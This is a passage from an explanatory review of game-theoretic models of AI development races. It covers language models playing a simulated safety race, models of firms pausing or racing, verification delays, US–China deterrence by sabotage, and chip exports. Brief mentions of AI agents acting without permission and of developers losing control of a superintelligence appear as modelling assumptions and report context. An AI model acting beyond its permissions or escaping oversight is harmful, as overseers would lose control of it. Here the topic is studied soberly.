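| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The evolutionary model predicts an abrupt change between the two higher risks, but neither the people nor these five language models showed one. The prediction depends on how strongly players favor successful strategies. Settings fitted to the experiment allow for much more random behavior and bring the prediction closer to what people did.

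GPT-5.4 nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but it didn't respond to its rival in the same way. When Pham and colleagues trained a separate program to predict each player's next choice, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the program's predictive weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4 nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was close to people on this measure, at 51%, but was unsafe in only 22% of its first five rounds. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in 33% of its first five rounds, but this average is unrepresentative because it was almost always unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

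People also varied more in how they played. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns. The human players showed all eleven, while GPT-5 nano followed just three in 95% of its games. An analysis that used copies of one language model to stand in for several companies would therefore leave out much of the variety that real decision-makers might show.

A short instruction telling a model that the company's executive was very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to their choices. The models' results therefore depend partly on how the researchers described the players.

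It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and correctly worked out expected payoffs only 17%. They did not report the same test for the models in the table, some of which are much more capable and may have made fewer mistakes.

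### From two companies to five

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, all controlled by copies of the same model. The share of unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of companies:

| Model | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |
| GPT-5 nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |

Position in the race affected GPT-5 nano's choices much more than GPT-5.4 nano's. Without instructions about risk, GPT-5 nano made unsafe choices 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33% of the time when it was last. GPT-5.4 nano did so 84% of the time in the lead and 87% in last place. When the instructions described a risk-seeking executive, GPT-5 nano was instead unsafe more often in the lead. Pham and colleagues think this may be because a company that is often unsafe tends to become the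 leader.

These races can't show whether extra competitors make a race more dangerous, because adding companies also changed the payoffs. In each round, the companies shared 4 points in proportion to their speed, and each safe company lost 1 point. If every company was safe, each gained 1 point per round with two companies, gained 0.33 with three, broke even with four and lost 0.2 with five. The final prize stayed at 100 points, so a tie was also worth less to each company as the number of companies grew.

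With a maximum risk of 60%, five companies that are always safe average about 18 points each, but one that is always unsafe against four safe rivals averages about 44. With two companies, the same switch from safe to unsafe lowers a company's average from 59 to 48.6. To separate the effect of extra rivals from the effect of smaller rewards, an experiment would have to change the number of companies while keeping each company's payoff from safe development the same.

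## Two AI developers deciding whether to slow down

In the two-company experiment, participants saw each other's choice after every round and tended to match it. Real developers may also want to match each other's restraint. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was inclined to support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In July, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build tools for slowing development.

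Fudenberg and Koh quote the two executives in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why coordination is hard. They first assume that each firm sees immediately when the other stops, then add a delay before it can see this.

### Stopping for good in full view

Two firms develop a technology at the same fixed speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, which is the chance of a disaster per unit of time, depends on how advanced the leading technology is. Once both firms stop, a disaster can no longer happen, and they keep earning from what they have built.

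If a firm continues for a moment, it raises its future profits by a small percentage but risks losing all of them. If its rival has just stopped at the same level, the firm should stop too when the hazard is at least as high as the percentage rate at which its own progress raises its profit. The ceiling is the lowest level at which this is true.

For example, let profit be proportional to exp(αx − βy), where x is the firm's own technology, y is its rival's, and α and β measure how strongly each affects profit. Suppose α is 0.5 and β is 0.25 per year of development, and the hazard starts at 0.1 per year and doubles annually. The hazard reaches the ceiling of 0.5 after about 2.3 years.

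Fudenberg and Koh prove by backward induction that no equilibrium carries the technology past the ceiling. If only one firm is still developing when the technology reaches the ceiling, its best choice is to stop. If both are, either one can stop, knowing that the other will see this and stop too. Continuing can't be better, because the firm would rather stop even if its rival's technology were frozen, and a rival that keeps developing only makes things worse. With three firms, if one stops at the ceiling, the other two are in the position just described. The same reasoning extends to any number of firms, provided that each can see when another stops.

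With this profit formula, the firms stop exactly at the ceiling in every equilibrium. Seeing each other's stops keeps them from going further, but they would have preferred to stop earlier. When both advance together, their profits grow at only α − β, or 0.25 a year, and the hazard reaches that level after 1.3 years. Stopping then would carry a 19% chance of disaster, compared with 44% at the ceiling.

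The gap is larger in a calibrated scenario. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months when three labs race and would last 69 months under a common rule.

### When a stop takes time to notice

Now suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. To isolate the effect, Fudenberg and Koh use a case in which the firms are already at the ceiling, so with full visibility both would stop immediately. The hazard is constant at 1 per unit of time, the discount rate is 0.1, and α and β are still 0.5 and 0.25. Payoffs are multiples of a firm's current profit rate:

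| What happens | Payoff to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| Both race forever | 1.18 |
| The firm stops and its rival never does | 0.74 |

Each developer wants to stop if it is sure its rival is stopping, and to race if it is sure its rival will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh describe this as a problem of coordination, not competition. Axios calls it a prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), but that label would fit only if each developer did better by racing whatever the other did.

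In a single-adversary model, the environment player would never stop, so a company's best reply is to race forever, which guarantees a payoff of 1.18. This guarantee is correct, but a company that plans by it will race even against a rival that would have stopped with it, and will miss the payoff of 10 from stopping together.

If the average delay is longer than 15 units of time, racing forever is an equilibrium, although stopping together is one too. A firm that stopped alone would lose market share and still risk the disaster for too long before its rival noticed. With a shorter average delay, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping. The limit of 15 is long, given that a disaster takes only one unit of time on average while the firms race. Stopping first is worth the risk even with a long delay because the payoff of 10 is so much higher than 1.18.

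Each firm would still rather stop second. If the average delay is 0.1, the firm that stops first gets 8.90, while a firm that continues until it learns of the stop gets 9.53. But each unit of time that both spend waiting lowers their payoffs by about 7.5, so waiting less than a tenth of a unit cancels the advantage. Fudenberg and Koh show more generally that, when detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot of the ceiling is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

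### Trust, and why faster detection can hurt

These results assume that each firm knows its rival is rational, meaning it will stop when that is in its interest. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that think their rival may be a type that never stops, as an environment player certainly is.

Suppose each firm gives its rival an 8% chance of being rational, which corresponds to odds of 0.09. The firms could agree on a date to stop. Each would then have to choose between stopping on that date and waiting for proof that the other had stopped. Without an agreement, a firm could stop first and hope that a rational rival would follow. The average payoffs in the same example are:

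| Average delay | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.25 | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

With a delay of 4, rational firms can keep the agreement because waiting for proof prolongs the risk of disaster. With a delay of 1, waiting adds so little risk that each firm would rather let the other stop first. The agreement collapses, and because stopping first is still worse than racing, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. With a delay of 0.25, a rational rival would respond so quickly that stopping first is better than racing forever.

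At this level of trust, faster detection therefore hurts when the average delay falls below about 2.3, and helps again once it falls below about 0.56. A regulator that improved monitoring only partway could make matters worse. But the result depends on the level of trust. If a firm thought its rival was as likely to be rational as not, stopping first would beat racing at all three delays in the table.

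Trust also matters when detection is fast. With a delay of 0.25, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives an upper limit on the probability that two rational firms race forever. The limit is 56% if each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is rational, and less than 0.5% if each thinks the chance is 50%. The true probabilities may be much lower.

### Pausing and starting again

AI companies can resume development after a pause. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the ceiling argument fails in this case, because a firm that stops can't rely on its rival to stay stopped. The threat to resume could keep a race going beyond the ceiling or lead both firms to stop before they reach it.

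*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI developers that can each change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it there is a hazard λ, even during a pause, because existing technology remains dangerous.

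The profit formula is the same as before, and r is the discount rate. Suppose g = 0.5, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, and the hazard is 0.8 whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. Both firms start exactly on the threshold.

If both develop at the safe speed of 0.5, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, their profits grow at g(α − β) = 0.5 and they face no risk. Pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4. If both race, their profits grow at 1 but they face the hazard, so racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.8), or about 0.357. Both prefer pacing, but whether they can sustain it depends on the hazard:

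| Hazard | Is always racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | No | Yes |

The cutoff of 0.5 is (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth that both firms get from racing instead of pacing. A firm can guarantee itself the racing payoff by racing, whatever its rival does. If the hazard is below 0.5, this guarantee is worth more than pacing, so no promise or threat can keep the firms at the safe speed. The guaranteed value then predicts their behavior well. At a hazard of 0.8, the guaranteed value is still 0.357, but a firm that relies on it gives up the chance to earn 0.4.

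A firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races will keep racing unless the hazard is above 1, a cutoff given by (1 − g)α. Slowing to the safe speed for a moment would avoid the hazard, but the leader would give up more growth than if its rival slowed down too. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, to 0.1 and 0.2 if g is 0.9. If the hazard rises with the distance above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount.

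The table uses a strict kind of equilibrium, in which firms respond only to the current position and must make their best choice from every position, including ones that never arise. Under the ordinary definition of a Nash equilibrium, two firms that start level can race forever, however high the hazard. If one is going to race regardless, the other loses profit by slowing down and doesn't make anyone safer.

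### How long can a secret race last?

Suppose now that a firm deploys each new model after a fixed delay L, and that its rival learns of the model only then. Profits and risks also begin at deployment. The two firms can sustain pacing if each develops at the safe speed as long as everything it knows about its rival is consistent with that speed, and otherwise races forever.

A firm that secretly races gains a lead before its rival can react. Until the rival reacts, the cheater's profits grow at α − βg = 1.5. Subtracting this from the discount rate plus the hazard, 3.8, gives 2.3. Once both race, profits grow at only 1, and the same subtraction gives 2.8, but the cheater keeps a lead of L/2. Measured from when the extra capability reaches the market, cheating is worth:

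(1 − e^(−2.3L))/2.3 + e^(−2.3L)/2.8

| Observation delay L | Value of racing in secret | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.357 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.373 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.386 | 0.4 |
| 0.35 | 0.400 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.410 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.427 | 0.4 |

The longest delay at which pacing can last, which Fudenberg and Koh call L*, is about 0.35. By then the cheater leads by about 0.17, which makes its profits roughly 19% higher than if its rival were level with it.

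L* rises with the hazard, from zero at a hazard of 0.5 to about 0.09 at 0.6 and 0.61 at 0.9. At a hazard of 1 or more, pacing can survive any delay. Rivals therefore most need to see each other's work when the risk is moderate, not when it is greatest.

The length of L* in months depends on what one unit of time represents. If a unit is a year, L* is about four months, but the firms then discount future profits at 300% a year. If a unit is ten years, the discount rate is a more ordinary 30% a year, the hazard is 8% a year, and L* is about three and a half years.

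### Replies without turns

Neither model has turns. Both firms can act at every moment, and neither sees what the other is choosing at that moment. Instead of an order of moves, the models have an observation delay, which is the time each firm needs to learn of a change and respond. With no delay, a firm that speeds up faces an immediate response, much as a chess player does. Its rival never responds if the delay is infinite, and racing in secret is then worth about 0.435. Varying the delay covers the cases between these two, so an analyst doesn't have to decide who moves first.

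In continuous time, unlike in a turn-based game, the players' strategies may not determine what happens, even without chance moves. Suppose two firms plan to race except when they are exactly on the safety threshold, where they develop at the safe speed. When they reach it, they could stay there or race straight past. Both paths fit the plan, because an instruction that applies for a single instant has no effect on how far they get. Fudenberg and Koh therefore have to add rules about which paths count.

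Firms can also choose to take turns. For some parameters, though not the ones used here, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms alternate risky bursts of development and both earn more than they would by pacing.

### Knowing what a rival can do and what it has done

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing every team's capability could make a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that getting information promptly can make restraint easier. These results concern different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose their precautions once, so no team can respond to another's choice. In *Racing to Ruin*, the firms know they start at the same level, and they later learn whether a rival has stopped. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the firms do observe capability, but because they know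 where the rival started, they can use its capability to tell whether it has kept to the safe speed.

An inspector's report confirming that a rival had paused could support restraint, but if it also revealed that the rival was only a few weeks behind, it could encourage the leading developer to cut corners. Neither paper includes both effects, so the net result is unknown.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs that immediately publish all their capability findings slow down to the coordinated pace, because they all work from the same frontier and none can race ahead.

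### How long internal models stay hidden

Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that AI companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic made Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally at least six weeks before announcing it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives an older example: OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work and iteration before releasing GPT-4. Of the 20 researchers who answered clearly in that study's interviews, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected a public release.

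If one time unit in the example is a year, a six-week delay is short enough to sustain pacing and a six-month delay is too long. But the time before release only roughly measures the observation delay. Rivals may hear of a model early through leaks or boasting, or may not learn its full abilities even after release, because a company can sell a weaker version and keep the original.

The model also assumes that a hidden AI system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its developer deploys it. In practice, companies use undeployed systems to speed up their own research. This probably makes a secret lead more valuable than in the example and shortens the tolerable delay.

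A pause can also be hard to see. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach had forced the company to pause its model training. A rival that wanted to respond would have needed some way to check his claim.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track internal research could shorten the delay. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, has tried something close to this. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. The assessment ended on March 16, and METR published the report about nine weeks later, on May 19. According to Globaia's summary, a later METR assessment of Anthropic alone ran from August to October 2026 and used benchmark scores for unreleased models.

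In the first report, METR examined the risk of AI agents operating without permission. The report was not designed to tell companies whether a rival was keeping to an agreed speed, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Companies could redact information about themselves, or leave the pilot without METR announcing it. In a pacing agreement, a firm that had started to race would have the most reason to use both options.

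Legal reporting may also help. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends what to disclose publicly and what to include in the private periodic reports called for by laws in California and New York and by the European Union's code of practice. A confidential report shortens the delay for a regulator, but it does so for a rival only if the regulator can tell the rival whether the company is complying.

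### How fast verification has to be

Fudenberg and Koh's limit on the delay stays the same throughout a period of restraint. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that the limit should shrink as the pause goes on, because computing power keeps growing while development is paused. A secret program that starts later has more chips and catches up faster.

Gan considers a leading country and a follower six months behind that agree to a 36-month pause. If the leader halts and the follower doesn't, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, longer than its six-month lag, because about 81% of its initial progress comes from the leader's ideas and it has fewer of these left to draw on as the gap closes. If both honor the pause for 12 months before the follower cheats, catching up would take only 8.6 months, and after 24 months only 5.7. Inspections that uncover cheating within ten months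 would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

Monitoring can deter cheating without catching every violation. In Gan's main example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both sides comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and restarts its own program. Cheating gains 0.7 if it works and loses 1.5 if it fails, so a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter it. At that level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

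As the time available gets shorter, inspectors need a higher rate of detection to keep this chance at 32%, and each side has to pay for it:

| Months into the pause | Months needed to catch up | Detection rate needed per month | Payoff from complying, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.2% | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.5% | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.4% | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.7% | 0.70 |

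Without an agreement, both countries race and get a payoff of 1.0. They are therefore willing to pay for enough monitoring only while catching up would take at least 6.9 months, which is true until month 18.9. If restarting development takes a month after cheating is discovered, the agreement works only until month 14.8, and if it takes two months, only until month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

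Rivals with similar capabilities have less time for an agreement. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months, so an agreement can't begin unless monitoring is cheaper. If two countries have equal capability, like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead. An agreement can then work only if a small lead isn't decisive. If a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed development, cooperation can last until month 12.4.

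The number of parties to watch may also grow. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that if dangerous capabilities come to require less computing power, more actors will be able to break an agreement and enforcement will become harder.

Gan's dates come from assumed payoffs and costs, and from his assumption that being overtaken during the pause is a serious loss in itself. In his scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader. But if the leader waits out the full 36 months and then restarts, it still reaches the most advanced level first, in month 39.6. If only the final winner mattered, the follower's cheating wouldn't be decisive.

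Whether cooperation is possible also depends on the assumed danger of a race. In the main example, a race has a 40% chance of catastrophe, but in the scenario Gan uses to model development, the chance is 80%. At that level, the leader would rather stay paused than answer cheating with a race, so its threat to restart isn't credible at first. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4.

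## The United States and China as two players

The leader and the follower in Gan's scenarios are countries, and each decides as a single actor. Other models of government rivalry over AI simplify in the same way, usually with the United States and China in mind. They leave out the companies that build AI, the suppliers that sell the chips, and the officials who disagree about what their own country should do.

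### When pausing is the selfish choice

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a state would gain by pausing work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically useful tasks. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if the winner loses control of its AI and causes a catastrophe. W measures the winner's advantage. In the model, a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers, and a winner that paused has none.

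Racing raises a state's capability by 0.15, and the more capable state is more likely to win. A number σ determines how much luck matters. It is the inverse of the decisiveness m in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. Suppose the states are equally capable, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. A state that races against a paused rival then wins 82% of the time. If C is 3, the formulas give a state these average payoffs:

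| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| Race | 0.33 | −0.03 |

Each state does best by matching its rival, so pausing together and racing together are both equilibria. A state should pause if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is below 52%. A worst-case planner would race regardless, because the worst payoff from racing is −0.03 and the worst from pausing is −0.19. It would then give up the chance of the 0.50 payoff from pausing together.

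If the two states are equal, racing is the only equilibrium when C is below 1.6, and pausing is the only one when C is above 8.9. More luck makes pausing easier to sustain. The cutoffs fall to about 0.8 and 2.2 when σ is 0.2, and they also fall when the winner's advantage is smaller.

An unequal race can have a different result. If one state leads by 0.2 and C is 2, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, but the follower races. This raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

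Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest if the state is worried enough about losing control. But their pause is temporary, and one state still wins in the end. The 0.50 for pausing together is an even chance of winning safely. A permanent ban would leave neither state with anything to win, so it could be harder to sustain.

They expect that adding more states would make pausing harder, though the race models discussed earlier give different results on the effect of extra competitors. If the states could move repeatedly, they think each might pause until further safety work was worth less than getting ahead. They also suspect that uncertainty about who leads would favor a pause. These are conjectures, because the model has only two states, which each move once, and a known gap between them.

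### Why a worse catastrophe might not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion. Two states can deploy artificial general intelligence at a cost of I. With probability π the AI is safe and worth V, of which the state that deploys second gets a share S. Otherwise, a catastrophe costs each state D. The average payoffs are:

Deploy first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

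Let the rival deploy first: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect which is larger. Suppose S is 0, π is 0.8, I is 10, D is 100 and V is 30. Deploying first is worth 24 − 20 − 10 = −6 and following is worth −20, so both states rush to deploy an AI that they expect to leave them worse off.

With these numbers, the same thing happens whenever V is between 12.5 and 37.5, a range that Tan calls the suicide region. Doubling D raises the upper end to 62.5 and leaves the lower end unchanged. A worse catastrophe therefore makes deployment a bad bet in more cases but doesn't stop anyone from deploying.

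The result depends on what Tan assumes about the rival. The comparison leaves out the option that neither state deploys, which would give both 0, a better result than −6. Tan says that a similar model with a stable pause describes states deciding whether to start a race, while his describes a race already under way. He also assumes that the rival would deploy at the same level of risk. If the rival would wait until its AI was 95% likely to be safe, the state would lose only 5 by following, and it should let the rival go first. D would no longer cancel out, and a larger D would be a stronger reason to wait.

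Distrust has the opposite effect. Suppose a state believes that its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%. With the same costs, it would deploy first if the AI had any value, because it would expect its deployment to prevent a more dangerous one.

Tan argues that the harm from a catastrophe would still cancel out between any two players in a larger race, but he doesn't solve that version. He describes the game as unfolding over time, but he derives his thresholds by comparing payoffs at a single moment and leaves the best time to deploy for later work. He expects reliable monitoring to ease the pressure early in a race, because a leader that knows its rival is far behind has time to be careful. Near the end, learning that the rival is about to succeed could make a state rush. Sharing the prize would reduce this danger. In the example with D at 100, giving the second state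 40% of the prize would delay deployment until V reached 62.5, the point at which the two states together would expect to gain.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In both models, a state can outrun its rival but can't stop it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the United States and China can already stop each other. A state that built superintelligence could use it to dominate its rivals, or could lose control of it and destroy them. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect a threatened state to sabotage its rival's project before it succeeds. The threatened state might start by secretly corrupting AI training, then attack power or cooling systems over the internet, and finally fire missiles at data centers.

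"Superintelligence Strategy" calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The argument uses backward induction in a two-player, turn-based game. If one state bids for dominance, the other sees the bid and prefers sabotage to defeat. The first state expects this, so it doesn't try.

For deterrence to work, each side has to see much of what the other is doing. It must distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that runs ordinary AI services. The main warning sign is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. Each side also needs to know whether its rival is protecting data centers against attack, for example by burying them. And it must know how far the rival is prepared to escalate, or it might mistake limited sabotage for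 the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest combining espionage with inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals cannot be expected to observe each other's AI progress well enough for deterrence to work. Chips and data centers are easier to count than improvements in algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model, which was released in January 2025 and needed much less computing infrastructure than its American rivals, surprised senior US officials. Research is also spread over many laboratories, a breakthrough might come too quickly for anyone to respond, and spies sent to monitor a project could steal its secrets.

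An example with invented numbers shows the danger of false alarms. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 large computing projects are bids for dominance. Spies recognize 90% of these, but they also raise an alarm over 10% of the harmless ones. They would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so if a state responded to every alarm with sabotage, about two out of three of its targets would be harmless.

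In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposals. They expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also don't think deterrence needs exact red lines, because states can talk to each other and begin with mild sabotage as a warning. They have a point that the danger doesn't come from MAIM alone. But a state that thinks it can hide its project has less reason to fear sabotage, so poor visibility also weakens deterrence.

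In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive lead when the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND object that a state loses its program whether it gives in or is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat of sabotage could still steer a state away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on protection.

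It is also unclear whether either side would carry out the threat. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, though they think clear evidence of an intelligence explosion might change this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025) warned earlier that better security could make covert sabotage impossible. Deterrence would then depend on threats to fire missiles, which they consider dangerously unstable.

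Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives rough probabilities for these doubts, assuming the United States is in the lead. He estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, a 60% chance that, if so, China will delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that all of this happens. These are personal judgments, but they show how a plan can be unlikely to work even when each step is fairly likely.

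Some RAND researchers would rather reduce the incentive to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasizes resilience.

### Can a country be one player?

Roussel and colleagues justify using two players by noting that computing infrastructure and talent are highly concentrated. Governments can also direct or block the firms involved. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese AI companies have close ties to their government and a duty to assist it. Delaney acknowledges that private companies make many of the key decisions in the United States, but he expects the government to take more control if China starts sabotaging AI projects. The two-player model is most convincing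 for decisions that only governments can make, such as a missile strike.

Even then, a government may not act like one person. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison examined the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The operation was supposed to be secret, but Soviet crews built the missile sites without camouflage, which is puzzling if the Soviet Union was a single rational planner. Allison attributed this to the crews following the routines they used at home, where they didn't camouflage such sites. He contrasted the rational planner with two other models of government, in which policy comes either from organizations following their routines or from bargaining among officials who want different things.

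Robert Putnam added the problem of domestic approval in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). He described a two-level game, in which a leader negotiates with a foreign government and with domestic groups at the same time. A leader's win-set is the set of agreements that could win approval at home, and a deal is possible only if the two leaders' win-sets overlap. Suppose that both countries would benefit from any AI pause of between 6 and 24 months. If the US Congress would accept at most 12 months and Chinese agencies would insist on at least 18, no deal is possible, but a model with one payoff per country would predict one.

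Companies can influence what a government wants. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how large technology firms have promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, a model that assumes both countries have a fixed desire to win may describe the argument made in Washington more accurately than it describes China's policy.

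### How accidents come to look like plans

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis found that leaders tend to see other governments as more centralized and coordinated than they are. Leaders know about the quarrels and blunders within their own government, but they usually see only what a rival government ends up doing, and they look for a plan that would explain it. Jervis drew on cases from diplomatic history, which can show that leaders make this mistake but not how often they make it.

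Mistaking a rival's accident for a deliberate move could be dangerous. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complained to President Kennedy that his forces could easily have taken it for a nuclear bomber. An internal compromise can mislead a rival too. If one ministry wants to ban a foreign chip and another wants unlimited imports, they may settle on small, irregular purchases, which could look like a negotiating tactic.

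The error can be large even if each piece of evidence is weak. Suppose an American analyst starts with a 10% suspicion that China is secretly racing to superintelligence. A Chinese company then buys a large number of chips, a ministry restricts an export, and a military institute publishes a paper on AI. Each event would have a probability of 0.9 if China were racing, and the analyst thinks it would have a probability of only 0.3 otherwise. If the events are otherwise independent, the analyst's suspicion should rise to 75%.

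But the company, the ministry and the institute may each have had their own reasons. If those reasons made each event 70% likely even without a race, the analyst's suspicion should rise to only 19%. In Roussel and colleagues' model with C at 3, a state should pause if the chance that its rival will race is below 52%. An analyst who sees a single plan would therefore recommend racing, while one who allows for separate motives would recommend a pause. If the United States then raced, it would give China a reason to race too, which could make the analyst's mistaken belief true.

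### Who wanted Nvidia's chips?

In December 2025, President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. Companies use these chips to train and run AI models. The decision is a simple test of a two-player model in which the United States chooses whether to sell and China then chooses whether to buy.

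If the countries are racing and the chips would strengthen Chinese AI, China would buy them if it could, so the United States refuses to sell. If the United States cares more about the revenue than about its lead, it sells, and China buys as many as it can. Neither version predicts that the United States will offer the chips and China will accept only a few.

In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The same month, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they would be able to buy a limited number, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026).

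By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Their US licenses reportedly allowed up to 100,000 each. But James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China was approving imports case by case, and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

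The small shipments are easier to understand if we consider each party separately. Nvidia wanted to sell, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly called US export controls a failure. Chinese AI developers wanted more computing power. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said the Chinese government wanted to temporarily ease a bottleneck in training AI but remained focused on technological self-sufficiency. Buying too many American chips would have taken customers from the Chinese chipmakers the government hoped to build up.

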